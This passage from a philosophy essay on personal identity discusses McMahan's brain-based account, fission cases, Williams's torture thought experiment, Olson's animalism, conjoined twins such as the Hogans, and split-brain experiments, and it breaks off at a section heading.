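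McMahan replies that Case One doesn't specify how long the operations take. If they are spread over fifty years, each new part works alongside the old ones for a long time before the next replacement, and it becomes part of the same brain, as new matter does in other organs. If the operations take less time, the old and new parts have less time to work together. Over some range of shorter periods, there is no fact about whether the patient survives, and if the period is shorter still, he does not. According to Labukt, McMahan suggests that replacing 1% of the brain twice a day for fifty days would fall within this range.

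Ordinary metabolism is not much slower than that. With a half-life of twenty days, more than 80% of the protein in a human brain would be new after fifty days. Speed alone therefore cannot explain why metabolism is harmless and the hundred operations are not. Labukt makes a similar point with an imaginary infection whose only symptom is hunger. One form reduces the half-life of the brain's molecules to ten days and lasts twenty days, while the other reduces it to two days and lasts four. Both leave a quarter of the original molecules, and it is hard to see why a patient should desperately hope for the slower one.

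A defender of McMahan can point to the size of the pieces, which McMahan also considers relevant. Most neurons last for most of a person's life, and metabolism replaces their molecules while the cells keep working, whereas surgeons who remove a hundredth of a brain take out whole cells. On this reply, a neuron survives a change of molecules as Locke's oak did, and a brain survives because its neurons do. This explains why both forms of the infection are harmless, but it does not obviously apply to a procedure that replaces neurons one at a time over many years.

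Labukt doubts that the size of the pieces could matter so much. A surgeon could replace 99.9% of a body at once and the rest a moment later, and this would technically be piecemeal. Sizes lie on a scale with no natural place to draw a line. The two ends of a scale can still differ without a sharp line between them, as McMahan's zone of indeterminacy allows. But McMahan needs to explain why the size of the pieces should determine whether a person survives, and it is a weak explanation that the parts had time to work together.

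Parfit and Labukt both reject the distinction but draw opposite conclusions. Parfit infers that even sudden replacement takes away nothing important. Labukt thinks sudden replacement takes away our reason for self-interested concern, and argues that normal metabolism must therefore do so too. On his view, we have almost no self-interested reason to care what happens to us in ten years, though he leaves open whether we will still exist by then. Most people would find it easier to believe Parfit or to tolerate McMahan's vague boundary.

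### Two critics and some replies

Oyowe's main criticism is that people who imagine these cases care more about their psychology than about their brains. Suppose a machine records a man's memories and character, wipes his brain, gives it an invented psychology, and puts the recording into a new copy of his body. One of the two people must be tortured. McMahan's account implies that a selfish man should choose the copy to be tortured, but Oyowe would firmly choose the original body with the wiped brain.

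McMahan could reply that the choice shows what people value, and that a person can value something more than her own survival. Many parents would rather be tortured than let their child be tortured, and someone might feel the same about the only remaining person with her memories and plans. This is a good reply about identity, but it gives less support to McMahan's further claim that a purely selfish person should care about the future of her own brain and not about a copy's.

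Oyowe also uses a case from Simon Beck. Surgeons remove the brains of Brown and Robinson, a machine swaps the brains' contents, and the surgeons put each brain into the other man's body. The man with Brown's body now has Robinson's brain and Brown's memories. McMahan has to say he is Robinson, and Oyowe thinks nobody would agree. But the man has Brown's body as well as Brown's mind, so people could judge him to be Brown because of either one. The case would be a fairer test of brain against psychology if the body belonged to a third man.

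Minemura (2026), in *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis*, objects that McMahan divides one being into two. An early foetus, a conscious adult and a patient in a vegetative state are all living human organisms. It seems strange to say that a new entity appears when consciousness begins and is gone when consciousness is lost for good, while the same organism stays alive throughout. McMahan compares a person and her organism to a statue and the bronze it is made of. Casting a statue creates something new without turning the bronze into a different sort of thing, and melting the statue destroys it without destroying the bronze. The comparison shows that the division is coherent, but McMahan still has to explain how a person and her organism can sit in the same chair and both seem to think, a problem that animalists have made one of their main arguments.

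Minemura also argues that McMahan overstates the role of the cerebrum (the brain's hemispheres) in consciousness. The cortex works with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, while the brainstem has to keep the person awake and the rest of the body has to keep conditions stable. Minemura concludes that consciousness depends on the life of the whole organism. McMahan can accept all of these facts, because a thing can be necessary for consciousness without being where consciousness occurs. A lamp needs a power station, but connecting it to a different station doesn't make it a different lamp. If neuroscientists find that the thalamus helps to produce the content of experience as well as keeping experience going, McMahan can add it to the parts that must survive. His view would be harder to defend if the heart and lungs also helped to produce that content.

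### Dividing a brain between two bodies

If personal identity requires having the same brain, Parfit's Replica is not the original person, because its brain is new. Fission, in which each half of a brain goes to a different body, is a harder case because both resulting people have part of the original brain.

McMahan approaches the case through two simpler operations. In the first, surgeons move both of a patient's hemispheres into a body whose hemispheres they have removed. If Brownson is Brown, this patient survives in the new body. In the second, surgeons destroy one hemisphere and transplant the other. People can survive losing a hemisphere to surgery or a stroke, so it is hard to see why this patient would not survive in a new body.

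Suppose that surgeons transplant each of a patient's hemispheres into a different body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two people who wake up Lefty and Righty. If the surgeons had destroyed one hemisphere, the person who received the other would have been the patient. If Lefty and Righty were both the patient, they would be the same person. But one could die while the other lived, so they are different people and cannot both be the patient. Choosing one would be arbitrary, because each has an equally good claim. The only remaining conclusion seems to be that the patient is neither and has ceased to exist.

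McMahan accepts this conclusion, which is why his criterion includes the words "without branching". The clause causes a problem here too, because it implies that the patient survives if only one half of her brain reaches a new body, but dies if both do. Accidentally destroying one half before its transplant would therefore save her life. She would also die if surgeons transplanted one half and left the other where it was.

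David Lewis held that nobody dies in the operation, because Lefty and Righty both existed all along and shared a body and every thought until then. This is possible if a person is made up of brief temporal parts, called stages, as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads that share a stretch before they fork look like one road there, and Lefty and Righty would likewise have looked like one person before the operation, even to themselves. Lewis's view is consistent with the logic of identity, but, as with the traveller in the cubicle, the number of people beforehand depends on what happens later.

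Parfit had a more specific objection. Suppose Lefty wants to survive before the operation but dies soon after it, while Righty lives for many years. Righty's long life does not give Lefty what he wanted, because Righty is somebody else.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that Lefty could not have had that wish. Lefty and Righty shared all their thoughts, so no thought could be about Lefty's survival in particular, and "let me survive" would not have picked out either of them. They could only want something for both. Lewis distinguishes a weak desire, "Let at least one of us survive", from a strong one, "Let all of us survive". Only the weak desire comes true, and Lewis thinks it must be the one that counts, because otherwise Righty too would lack what matters in survival, and he plainly has it.

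The answer is ingenious, but it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. Lewis wanted to preserve the ordinary belief that what matters to people is their own survival, but he ends up saying that Lefty gets what matters despite dying within days. He also has to attribute the weak desire to everyone, including people who have never heard of fission, since any of them might unknowingly be about to divide.

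Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. If only the right hemisphere had been successfully transplanted, the patient would have survived as Righty and had everything she could want from survival. What happens to the left hemisphere in another room makes no difference to her relation to Righty, so that relation still contains everything that matters when both transplants succeed. But she is not Righty in that case, so identity cannot be what matters.

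Anyone who rejects this but keeps the no-branching rule would have to say that the patient has a strong selfish reason to bribe the nurse to drop one of the hemispheres. Hardly anyone would want to say that, which makes Parfit's argument very persuasive. Its weakest step is the assumption that what matters depends only on the relation between the patient and Righty. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Lacewing also questions whether people can have selfish concern for someone they know to be somebody else. He suspects that the concern makes sense in the imaginary case only because we still assume that identity is somehow involved.

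McMahan agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters in survival, but disagrees about what does. Parfit thinks it is psychological connectedness and continuity with any cause, which an exact copy of you, a Replica, would have. McMahan thinks it is mainly the survival of the parts of the brain that produce consciousness. One of Labukt's examples supports McMahan here. A truthful demon will scan you without harming you and build your Replica on Mars. He will then make either you or your Replica as happy as possible and the other as miserable as possible, and he lets you choose which. Parfit's view implies that you have no selfish reason to prefer either outcome, yet it seems absurd to decide by tossing a coin. The example does not threaten the argument from fission, because neither of the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, has the advantage of having stayed put.

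### What fission assumes about real brains

The argument that two people cannot both be the patient rests on logic, but the claim that either hemisphere alone would have been the patient depends on facts about brains.

One such fact is that a single hemisphere can sustain a person, and the main evidence is people who live with only one working hemisphere. How much this evidence shows depends on the theory. On Parfit's view, each half must also preserve enough of the patient's memories, beliefs and character. McMahan requires only the capacity for consciousness, so on his view it would not matter if Righty woke up unable to speak.

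The argument also assumes that surgeons could separate the hemispheres cleanly. The hemispheres share one brainstem, and nobody could cut it in two and leave both halves working. McMahan therefore imagines attaching each hemisphere to the brainstem already in the recipient's body. This works if the brainstem only switches consciousness on and off. He thinks it likely that the brainstem also affects the emotional tone of experiences and memories, which would leave Lefty and Righty slightly altered. But if some mental states occur in the brainstem, Lefty and Righty would each combine part of the patient's mind with part of a stranger's. McMahan admits that it might then be unclear whether the patient's mind or the stranger's survived. That would cast doubt on the claim that one hemisphere would have been enough for the patient to survive.

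*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* argues that a person's mind depends heavily on features of the body beyond the brain, so even a perfectly transplanted brain would produce a somewhat different psychology in a new body. McMahan reports that researchers have removed animals' brains and kept them briefly alive in fluid or in other animals. These experiments show that brain tissue can survive a move, but they are little evidence of whose mind, if anyone's, would result. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, considers brain and cerebrum transplants theoretically possible but argues that an accurate account of them would never separate the person from the animal.

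Philosophers can reply that fission needs only to be conceivable. This is right about the logical point, because a relation that could hold between one person and two later people cannot be identity, even if it never does. But the judgement that Lefty would have been the patient if he had been the only survivor depends on imagining a brain split neatly into two halves, each carrying a complete mind. That judgement becomes harder to defend as the imagined case more closely matches real anatomy.

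Callosotomy is the nearest thing to fission that surgeons perform, and in 1995 McMahan mentioned it as a possible real case of branching. If it did produce two minds, his no-branching clause would seem to imply that the original patient had ceased to exist. In *The Ethics of Killing*, he concluded that these patients have one mind with two centres of consciousness, because what happens in the two centres is well enough integrated in everyday life. Oyowe considers this inconsistent, since McMahan had denied that connections among the contents of a mind matter. But McMahan denied only that a person needs these connections to persist over time. He can still use them to count the minds in a brain at a single time, though he would then need to explain how much integration one mind requires.

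## Arguments for the living body as the ground of identity

### One procedure, told twice

*The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) describes a person, A, who faces torture after a machine has replaced his memories and character. The story is a standard argument for bodily continuity, but it can also support the brain as the ground of identity, because A keeps both his brain and the rest of his body. Williams paired it with an equally convincing argument against bodily continuity.

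That argument comes from the version in which A and B seem to swap bodies. Suppose A is prone to anxiety and B has terrible memories, and each hopes the machine will free him of his trouble. Afterwards, the person with A's body says he never suffered from anxiety, but he is disappointed that he still has his terrible memories. The person with B's body is still anxious. Anyone watching would say that the two men had changed bodies and kept their troubles.

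In the torture version, A's captor reveals the plan a little at a time. A will forget the warning, then everything else he remembers. He will then acquire false impressions of his past that match the life of another living man. Williams finds no point at which the news should make A less afraid. He suggests that the fear rests on the principle that no state of mind, except one such as unconsciousness, prevents a person from feeling pain. Torture hurts whatever the victim believes or remembers, whereas a man terrified of heights need not dread standing on a mountain if someone will cure his phobia first.

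One might object that this version leaves out B's body, where A will end up. Williams replies with six operations on A, each followed by torture:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, by a method that leaves B as he was.
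6. The same thing happens, and B also receives A's character and memories.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain after the first operation, and Williams sees nothing in the next four that should remove that reason. The sixth does the same to A as the fifth and differs only in what happens to B. If the person tortured after the sixth operation is not A, then neither is the exactly similar person tortured after the fifth. But nobody else is A after the fifth operation either, so A must have ceased to exist by then. Anyone who believes that A has ceased to exist has to explain which change ended his life.

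Perhaps there is no exact point at which A ceases to exist. Williams thinks this answer might satisfy an observer but would be useless to A. If A knows that one of five people, himself included, will be hurt, he can be partly afraid, because the victim will turn out either to be him or not. But if nothing could settle whether the victim is A, he cannot imagine the pain without assuming that it is or isn't his. This is a problem for A, but it is weaker evidence about identity, since people may be unable to fear something in a way that matches a borderline case. The series also has the usual weakness of arguments by small steps, because changes that each seem to preserve A can together end his existence.

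The two versions describe the same procedure, so they cannot both be right about who suffers. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, explains that much of the later debate concerns point of view. Imagining the procedure from the outside favours psychological continuity, while imagining it from the inside favours the body. Williams noticed that this is the opposite of what philosophers tended to expect, because they thought the inside view would draw attention to the mind. If a change of viewpoint can reverse a judgement, how strongly we hold it is poor evidence that it is true.

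Some thought experiments depend more on logic than on people's reactions, so the story does not threaten the whole method. *Back to the self and the future* (Beck, 1998) reports that some philosophers have concluded that it does. One person cannot be identical with two, however anyone imagines the case. But the usual judgement that Brownson is Brown is a reaction, and people mostly form it by imagining the patient from the outside.

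Williams's conclusion was hesitant. He thought the swap seemed convincing partly because the experimenter had made it so tidy. The experimenter could have stopped at the fifth operation, or produced two people with A's character, and then nobody would have known how to describe the result. Williams suggested that a selfish A should perhaps have the person with B's body tortured, but he admitted this would be risky.

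Even if that is the right choice, it does not favour the body over the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Paul Snowdon that separates the two. You have a tumour that will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a donated one. The operation will destroy your memories and plans, and may give you the donor's. Snowdon claims only that it isn't obvious you would die, so a brain transplant might be like a liver transplant. That is fair, but Oyowe used a similar replacement to argue that the word "you" can produce the fear of torture by itself. Animalists need a reason to think the patient is the body on the table, and that reason can't depend on calling the body "you".

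### The animal in the chair

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, offers such a reason in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human animal is sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore, you are that animal.

The conclusion means that you and the animal are numerically identical, but it does not settle what the animal can survive. Olson argues separately that a human animal can persist without any mental continuity, since it begins as an embryo with no mind and may end in a vegetative state. Together, these claims imply that you were once an embryo, which the embodied mind account denies. Olson points out that people looking at an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old foetus readily believe they are seeing someone who will later go to school.

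The argument is valid, so its opponents have to reject a premise. Few deny that human animals exist, and denying it would also rule out most of the other things we might be, such as parts of animals or things made of the same matter as animals.

Denying that the animal thinks is more common, but Olson asks what could stop it. It has a healthy human brain, a long education and other thinkers to talk to. If it still cannot think, then presumably dogs cannot either. Shoemaker answers that mental states are partly defined by what they cause, as an intention is by the action it leads to, and that a thinker must therefore persist wherever its psychology continues. Animals do not persist in this way, so he concludes that they are not thinkers. Olson objects that human organisms would then lack consciousness despite being physically just like conscious beings and behaving like them. This consequence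 counts heavily against a theory whose main appeal is that it fits our intuitions about transplants.

Most defenders of the constitution view also deny that the animal strictly thinks. They hold that a person and an animal are made of the same matter but are different things, because they can survive different changes. If they allow that the animal thinks, they must reject the third premise and accept that there are two thinkers in the chair. David Lewis suggested that in ordinary life we count such closely related things as one. Olson accepts that this would let him sign a copyright form as the sole author of his essay, but he still finds it strange that a second being wrote it.

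He also asks how you could know which of the two you are. If you conclude that you are the person and not the animal, the animal would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, and it would be wrong.

Harold Noonan replied that "I" refers only to a person, and that a person must be something that persists through psychological continuity. When the animal thinks "I am a person", the thought is therefore about the person and is true. Olson calls the proposal ingenious, but argues that if ordinary human animals are not people, being a person no longer has any psychological or moral importance, because beside every person there would be a being just as rational and self-aware that was not a person. The proposal explains how nobody is mistaken, but only by adopting a rule about words under which the animal cannot think about itself.

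*Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* accepts the extra thinkers but argues that they are harmless. On this view, it is common sense that two things can share the same matter for a while, as a statue and its bronze do. A person and an animal sharing matter is no more troubling than the two people who, on Lewis's account, share a body before fission. But shared matter is the easier part to accept. The harder part is how someone could know whether they are the person or the animal, a problem that doesn't arise for a statue and its bronze because neither can think.

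McMahan and Parfit avoid this difficulty by holding that a person is the part of the animal that thinks. On their view, the animal thinks only in the sense that this part does, as a radio makes a sound because its loudspeaker does, so the animal and the part are not rival thinkers. Olson's question about what stops an animal from using its brain to think applies here too. We say that an animal digests food with its stomach, not that only the stomach really digests. It is also hard to say which part would be the thinker, since different areas of the brain contribute to seeing, remembering and deciding. But animalists cannot simply dismiss thinking parts, because a brain might go on thinking after surgeons had removed it from the animal.

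### A brain without a body

Olson argues that if surgeons moved your cerebrum into another head, you would not go with it, though most people would say you would. A detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is, so the operation moves an organ from one animal to another. If the surgeons leave your lower brain intact, your body may stay alive, and on Olson's view you are still there, without a cerebrum. The recipient remembers your life and sincerely but wrongly believes she is you.

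Olson explains the usual judgement that a person goes where her mind goes as a habit formed in real life, where anyone whose mind continues yours is always the same animal as you. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* objects that this does not explain why people favour the mind so strongly when mind and animal are separated. Fingerprints also go with the same mind in real life, but nobody thinks a person would follow her fingerprints onto another body. Olson could answer that people care about minds and not about fingerprints. He also points out that continuity of mind is not enough for identity in fission, so a transplant of the whole cerebrum might be another case where it is not enough.

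In 2007 the philosopher Mark Johnston posed a harder version of the problem, in which the operation stops halfway. The surgeons keep the brain alive in a vat and stimulate it so that it continues to think and remember. Johnston calls the result a "remnant person". It is hard to deny that someone is there, but if a brain is not an animal, that person is not an animal either.

Animalists then have to explain where the remnant person came from. If she did not exist before, the surgeons created a person merely by cutting away the tissue around a brain. If they then put the brain into a new head, they destroy her merely by giving her a body. If she did exist before, she was already thinking inside the animal's head, so there were two thinkers all along, and animalists lose their best argument against their opponents.

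One response is to count the brain in the vat as an animal that has lost nearly all its other parts. Francescotti notes in *Animalism with Psychology* that van Inwagen and Olson have both allowed for this possibility when the whole brain survives. A whole brain includes the brainstem, which regulates breathing and other vital functions, so there is some reason to consider it a living organism. This is much less plausible for a cerebrum alone, and critics can change the thought experiment so that only a cerebrum is in the vat.

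Other animalists allow psychology to help determine what an animal can survive. Langford holds that when there is only one candidate, either biological or psychological continuity is enough for us to persist. On this view, you go with your cerebrum into the vat if your body dies, but the view doesn't settle what happens to you if your body remains alive. Madden holds that you go wherever enough of the capacities typical of a human animal go. He points out that a cerebrum carries many of them, including recognising faces, telling stories and judging how much time has passed. But the body left behind can still grow, digest and sweat, and Francescotti doubts that the cerebrum clearly has more of these capacities than the body.

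Francescotti proposes that you are whatever is physically continuous with you and has at least as much of your psychology as any rival. On this view, you were once an embryo, which had no rival, and you could become a cerebrum in a vat. This gives the answers most people want, but it makes an animal's survival depend on whether something else has more of its mind. Animalism was attractive partly because it seemed to make identity independent of psychology.

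### Two heads and one body

Conjoined twins are a real case, unlike the imagined transplants and vats. Abigail and Brittany Hensel have dicephalus, a condition in which twins are joined below the neck. *Holism, Narrative, and Paradox* (Cheung, 2023) quotes McMahan's description of them. They have two heads, two hearts and two stomachs, but they share a rib cage, a liver, intestines and a reproductive system. Each girl feels sensations only on her own side and controls only the limbs on that side. Each has her own character and private mental life, and nobody doubts that they are two people.

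McMahan argues that there is only one organism. If so, the girls cannot both be identical with it, since they would then be identical with each other. He considers three replies an animalist could give. Two accept that there is only one organism. On one of these, it is a single person with a divided mind, and on the other, it is a single being with two minds. McMahan rejects both because they deny that either girl exists as an individual in her own right.

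The third and most promising reply is that the girls are two overlapping organisms. McMahan compares this to saying that a plane with controls for both a pilot and a copilot is two planes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Hensels have two hearts and two stomachs as well as two brains. But most of their organs work together to support one life, so their anatomy does not clearly favour either count. If the best reason for counting two organisms is that there are two minds, then animalists are using psychology to decide what counts as an organism.

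McMahan concludes that the rest of us are not organisms either, because the Hensels are not a different kind of being from other people. An animalist could reply that most people are animals but the Hensels are not. This would weaken the theory considerably, since Olson claims that all human people are animals.

Tim Campbell and McMahan developed the argument in 2016. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the philosophers who think that we are parts of animals, perhaps something like brains. Campbell and McMahan also discuss cephalopagus, in which twins' bodies are joined at the head and may share a single face. If two such bodies had only one brain, there would seem to be two organisms and one person, who could not be identical with both. These cases are strong evidence against counting people by counting organisms, but weaker evidence that a person is a brain, since someone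 who grounds identity in consciousness would also count two people in the Hensels' case.

### What is known about the Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Vancouver in 2006, are joined at the head. Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011) reported that each has her own organs and limbs, so they are almost certainly two organisms. They are philosophically interesting because they may share some experiences.

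*Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* describes a review that found shared brain tissue in about 30% of twins joined at the head, but the position of the connection between the girls' brains seems to be unique. Their neurosurgeon believes that a thin band of tissue connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory information. Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, reported that numerous neuroscientists who saw a single brain image were reluctant to confirm the exact anatomy, although many thought the brains were probably connected.

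The most direct evidence of shared sensation comes from a test the neurosurgeon did when the girls were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, which processes vision. The test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. But he did not publish the results, and scalp electrodes locate brain activity poorly. Because the girls' skulls are fused, the electrodes on one might have detected activity in the other's brain. A real response in Krista's visual cortex would show that a signal had reached it, but not that she saw the light.

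Some later writers have claimed more than this. Squair's (2012) literature review, *Craniopagus*, draws on the test in Dominus's article and states that the girls can see out of each other's eyes.

Their neurologist tried a simpler test during a check-up. She gave Tatiana a stuffed turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what her sister was holding. Krista answered, "Robin?" The neurologist considered this close enough to support a sensory connection. But it was a single trial, the answer was wrong, and a robin is an easy guess for a child who has learned in some other way that the toy is a bird. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested that one twin might feel the other's small movements and associate them with a familiar toy.

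Dominus spent five days with the family and saw more. Each girl could sometimes name a toy that only her sister could see, or point to where someone was touching her sister. At other times they failed. When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot, out of Krista's sight, Krista said, "Now do me." A careful reporter's observations deserve some weight, but she was not running an experiment. The girls could feel each other move, and nobody counted their successes and failures.

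The family's stories are weaker evidence still. In Dominus's version of one of the best known, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue when Krista is eating it. In *A case of shared consciousness*, the philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020) writes that Tatiana enjoys the ketchup and Krista objects. The mix-up shows how easily details change when nobody has recorded them systematically, though it does not show that nothing happened.

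Some of the most striking claims come from television documentaries, including that each girl can move some of her sister's limbs and that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane found that, by 2020, nobody had published a thorough first-hand scientific report on the twins. He suggests an easy test of the silent conversations, in which the girls silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) had already raised the question of why nobody had tested their shared perception, and warned that the special abilities parents see in their children often vanish in formal tests.

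The available evidence makes it likely that some information passes between the girls' brains, but it does not establish that they share experiences, which would require the same experience to belong to both. If someone pinches Krista's arm and both girls feel it, there might be one pain that belongs to both or two matching pains. Cochrane admits that no practical test could tell these apart. The girls' own reports couldn't either, because two separate pains could be exactly alike.

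He argues for a shared pain on more general grounds. Brains do not seem to send everything to a single place where it becomes conscious, so he infers that the conscious features of a pain occur wherever the brain processes them. Some of that processing happens in Krista's thalamus or earlier, before the signal crosses to Tatiana. If it contributes to what both girls feel, they share that part of the experience. The argument's weak point is its assumption that this early processing is part of the conscious experience. If the processing only prepares a signal that each girl's cortex then makes conscious, there are two pains.

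In either case, there appear to be two subjects. The girls have different preferences, they quarrel, and one can sleep while the other is awake. In one of the documentaries, Krista said that she had felt Tatiana's fall from a sledge but that it had not hurt her. The Hogans therefore fit the rule of one subject for each organism, even if they share some experiences. They may, though, challenge the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject.

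## Experiments in which the two hemispheres could not share what they knew

The Hogan twins may have two brains that share some information. Split-brain patients, whom researchers have tested since the early 1960s, are the reverse case: each has a single brain whose halves fail to share information. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) reported that six months to a year after a commissurotomy, a patient without other major brain damage could usually get through a routine medical examination without anyone noticing a problem. The failures appear when an experimenter controls what reaches each hemisphere.

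### Keeping information on one side

Ronald Myers started the split-brain studies in animals at the University of Chicago in the 1950s, and Roger Sperry's laboratory carried out many variations of them. As LeDoux and colleagues explain in their history of consciousness research, the surgeons cut the commissures and also the optic chiasm, where some fibres from each eye cross over. Each eye then sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. An animal that had learned a task with one eye covered could not do it when the other eye was covered, but it could learn the task again from the beginning. Animals with only the chiasm cut did well with either eye, so the commissures must normally carry the learning between the hemispheres.

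In a more striking version, described in Sperry's *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977), polarising filters sent different images from the same panels to each monkey's two hemispheres. Over the same series of choices, one hemisphere was shown that circles earned food and the other that crosses did. The monkeys learned both habits, although the hemisphere controlling the working hand tended to learn faster.

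Surgeons leave the optic chiasm intact in people, so Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's student, briefly flashed images to one side of a central dot while the patient looked at the dot. In touch tests, the patient wears a blindfold or holds an object out of sight. Eran Zaidel later fitted patients with a contact lens that blocked half the view, so they could study a picture for up to half an hour while only one hemisphere received it.

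The experimenter also varies how the patient answers. Speech and the right hand depend mainly on the left hemisphere, and the left hand depends mainly on the right hemisphere. In an uncrossed trial, the hemisphere that receives the information also controls the answer. In a crossed trial, the other hemisphere controls the answer. A patient with a disconnection syndrome succeeds on uncrossed trials and fails on crossed ones.

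The uncrossed trials are essential because people can fail a test for many reasons. A woman who cannot name the spoon in her left hand may have a numb hand, or she may not understand the task. If the same hand can then find a matching spoon in a pile of objects, neither explanation works. Most likely, information about the spoon has not reached the brain areas that control her speech.

### Objects that patients could find but not name

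Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* gives the example of a patient who quickly names a key held in her hidden right hand but cannot identify it aloud when she holds it in her left. In early experiments, Sperry's patients could use the left hand to find an object whose name had appeared on the left, or even one that the examiner had only described, as "a measuring instrument" or a "container for liquids".

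Neurologists at the time believed that the right hemisphere could not understand words. The belief was so strong that Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons, withdrew his name from the first papers on the subject. A sceptic could argue that the left hemisphere had heard the description and guided the left hand. Sperry relied on follow-up questions to exclude this. After a patient chose correctly with the left hand, the experimenters asked about the choice, and the patient's spoken answers showed no knowledge of it.

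In a recorded test of a patient known as Joe, or J.W. in research papers, the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. According to de Haan and colleagues, his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

Patients also failed to compare things across the midline. They could not say whether words or shapes on opposite sides of the dot were the same, or whether they were holding the same shape in both hands (Corballis, 2010). *Interhemispheric Integration* (Gazzaniga, 1988) reports results for V.P., a woman who still had a few fibres at the front and back of the callosum. She had to say whether two circles were the same size. She was correct on 35 of 40 trials when both circles appeared on the right, and on 30 of 40 when both appeared on the left. With one circle on each side, she was correct on 45 of 80 trials, and guessing would have given her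 about 40.

As in the key-ring test, a patient may fail to combine the two halves of a display into a single idea. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog" but draws a fire with his left hand, and he never reports a hot dog. This is a failure of access unity, but it leaves open whether his experiences are also phenomenally divided.

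The surgery seems to block precise information, such as the identity of an object, much more than it blocks general impressions. Myers (1984) found that patients who could not name complicated pictures shown on the left could still say something relevant about them, such as their category or whether they were pleasant. Sperry found that emotions spread quickly to both hemispheres, probably through the brainstem, and could help a patient guess aloud what a picture showed. Later experiments found that patients can usually report that something appeared on the left, even if they cannot say what it was.

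### A boy who spelled his answers

Most patients could answer with the left hand only by pointing, drawing or choosing. P.S., a teenage boy whose right hemisphere supported unusually good language, could spell. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) asked him questions aloud, leaving out the key words and flashing them in his left visual field. He answered by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. He spelled "Paul" when asked "Who are you?" and "Liz" when asked for his favourite girl. He could not name the flashed words on any of these trials.

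In the answer that became famous, P.S. spelled "automobile race" when asked what job he would pick if he had his choice. He often said aloud that he was going to be a draftsman, and when someone asked what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." These are different questions, and plenty of boys with an intact callosum would answer the first with racing and the second with something more realistic. Some later accounts nevertheless describe the answers as coming from two hemispheres with different ambitions.

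P.S. also rated words on a scale from good to bad. In one session he rated them more negatively when they appeared on the left than on the right. About a month later, with a different set of words and a different scale, the two ratings were identical for 12 of 16 words. These results are hard to interpret because people's ratings vary from moment to moment and he rated each word only once from each side. LeDoux and colleagues warned in 1977 that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. The best evidence from his case is that he repeatedly gave sensible answers to questions whose key words he could not say.

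### Reasons invented afterwards

P.S. also helped show what patients do when they notice an action whose cause they cannot report. When the command "stand up" appeared on his left, he stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch." In the best-known test, he saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He then chose related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, and explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. According to *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, a university teaching page, the explanations in this experiment were stated as fact rather than as guesses.

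Gazzaniga called the process behind these explanations the interpreter and located it in the left hemisphere. LeDoux and colleagues connect it with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when events do not match their expectations and try to reduce the discomfort. P.S. found himself standing without having decided to stand, so he supplied a reason.

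His explanation is good evidence that the command had not reached the areas that control his speech, since otherwise he could have mentioned it. It is weaker evidence of anything peculiar to split brains, because people with intact brains also justify their choices after making them, and the question "Why did you do that?" prompts them to give a reason. The surgery let the experimenters know the true cause of the action and see that his explanation was wrong.

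Patients do not always invent a reason for what they do. Koch describes a filmed interview in which a neurologist asked a split-brain patient how many seizures she had had since her operation. She held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. After several more attempts, she held up three fingers on the right and one on the left at the same time. When the neurologist pointed this out, she said her left hand often did things on its own, but she gave no reason for what it had done. Eventually she cried with frustration.

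### The guessing game

De Haan and colleagues describe a 1982 game that MacKay and MacKay based on Joe's difficulty. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, then had him guess it aloud. After each guess he pointed with his left hand, up if the digit was higher than his guess and down if it was lower, until he said the right one.

It looks as if someone who knows the answer is giving hints to someone who does not. But De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may know the digit all along and only have trouble putting it into words. The hints would then help him the way a first letter helps someone with a name on the tip of her tongue.

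This rival reading has to explain why Joe could easily say other digits while he was guessing. His word-finding problem would have to affect only the digits he had just seen on the left, which would be very odd. The same pattern is just what one would expect if information from the left could not reach his speech areas. Asking Joe whether the digit was higher than five could help to separate the two readings. If he knew the digit and lacked only its name, he should be able to say "yes" or "no" correctly without help from his left hand.

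Even if he failed, that would not show that he was two people, because one subject might be able to use a piece of knowledge with his hand but not with his voice. MacKay and MacKay themselves thought the exchange gave no sign of two separate wills.

### Three complete cuts and one centimetre

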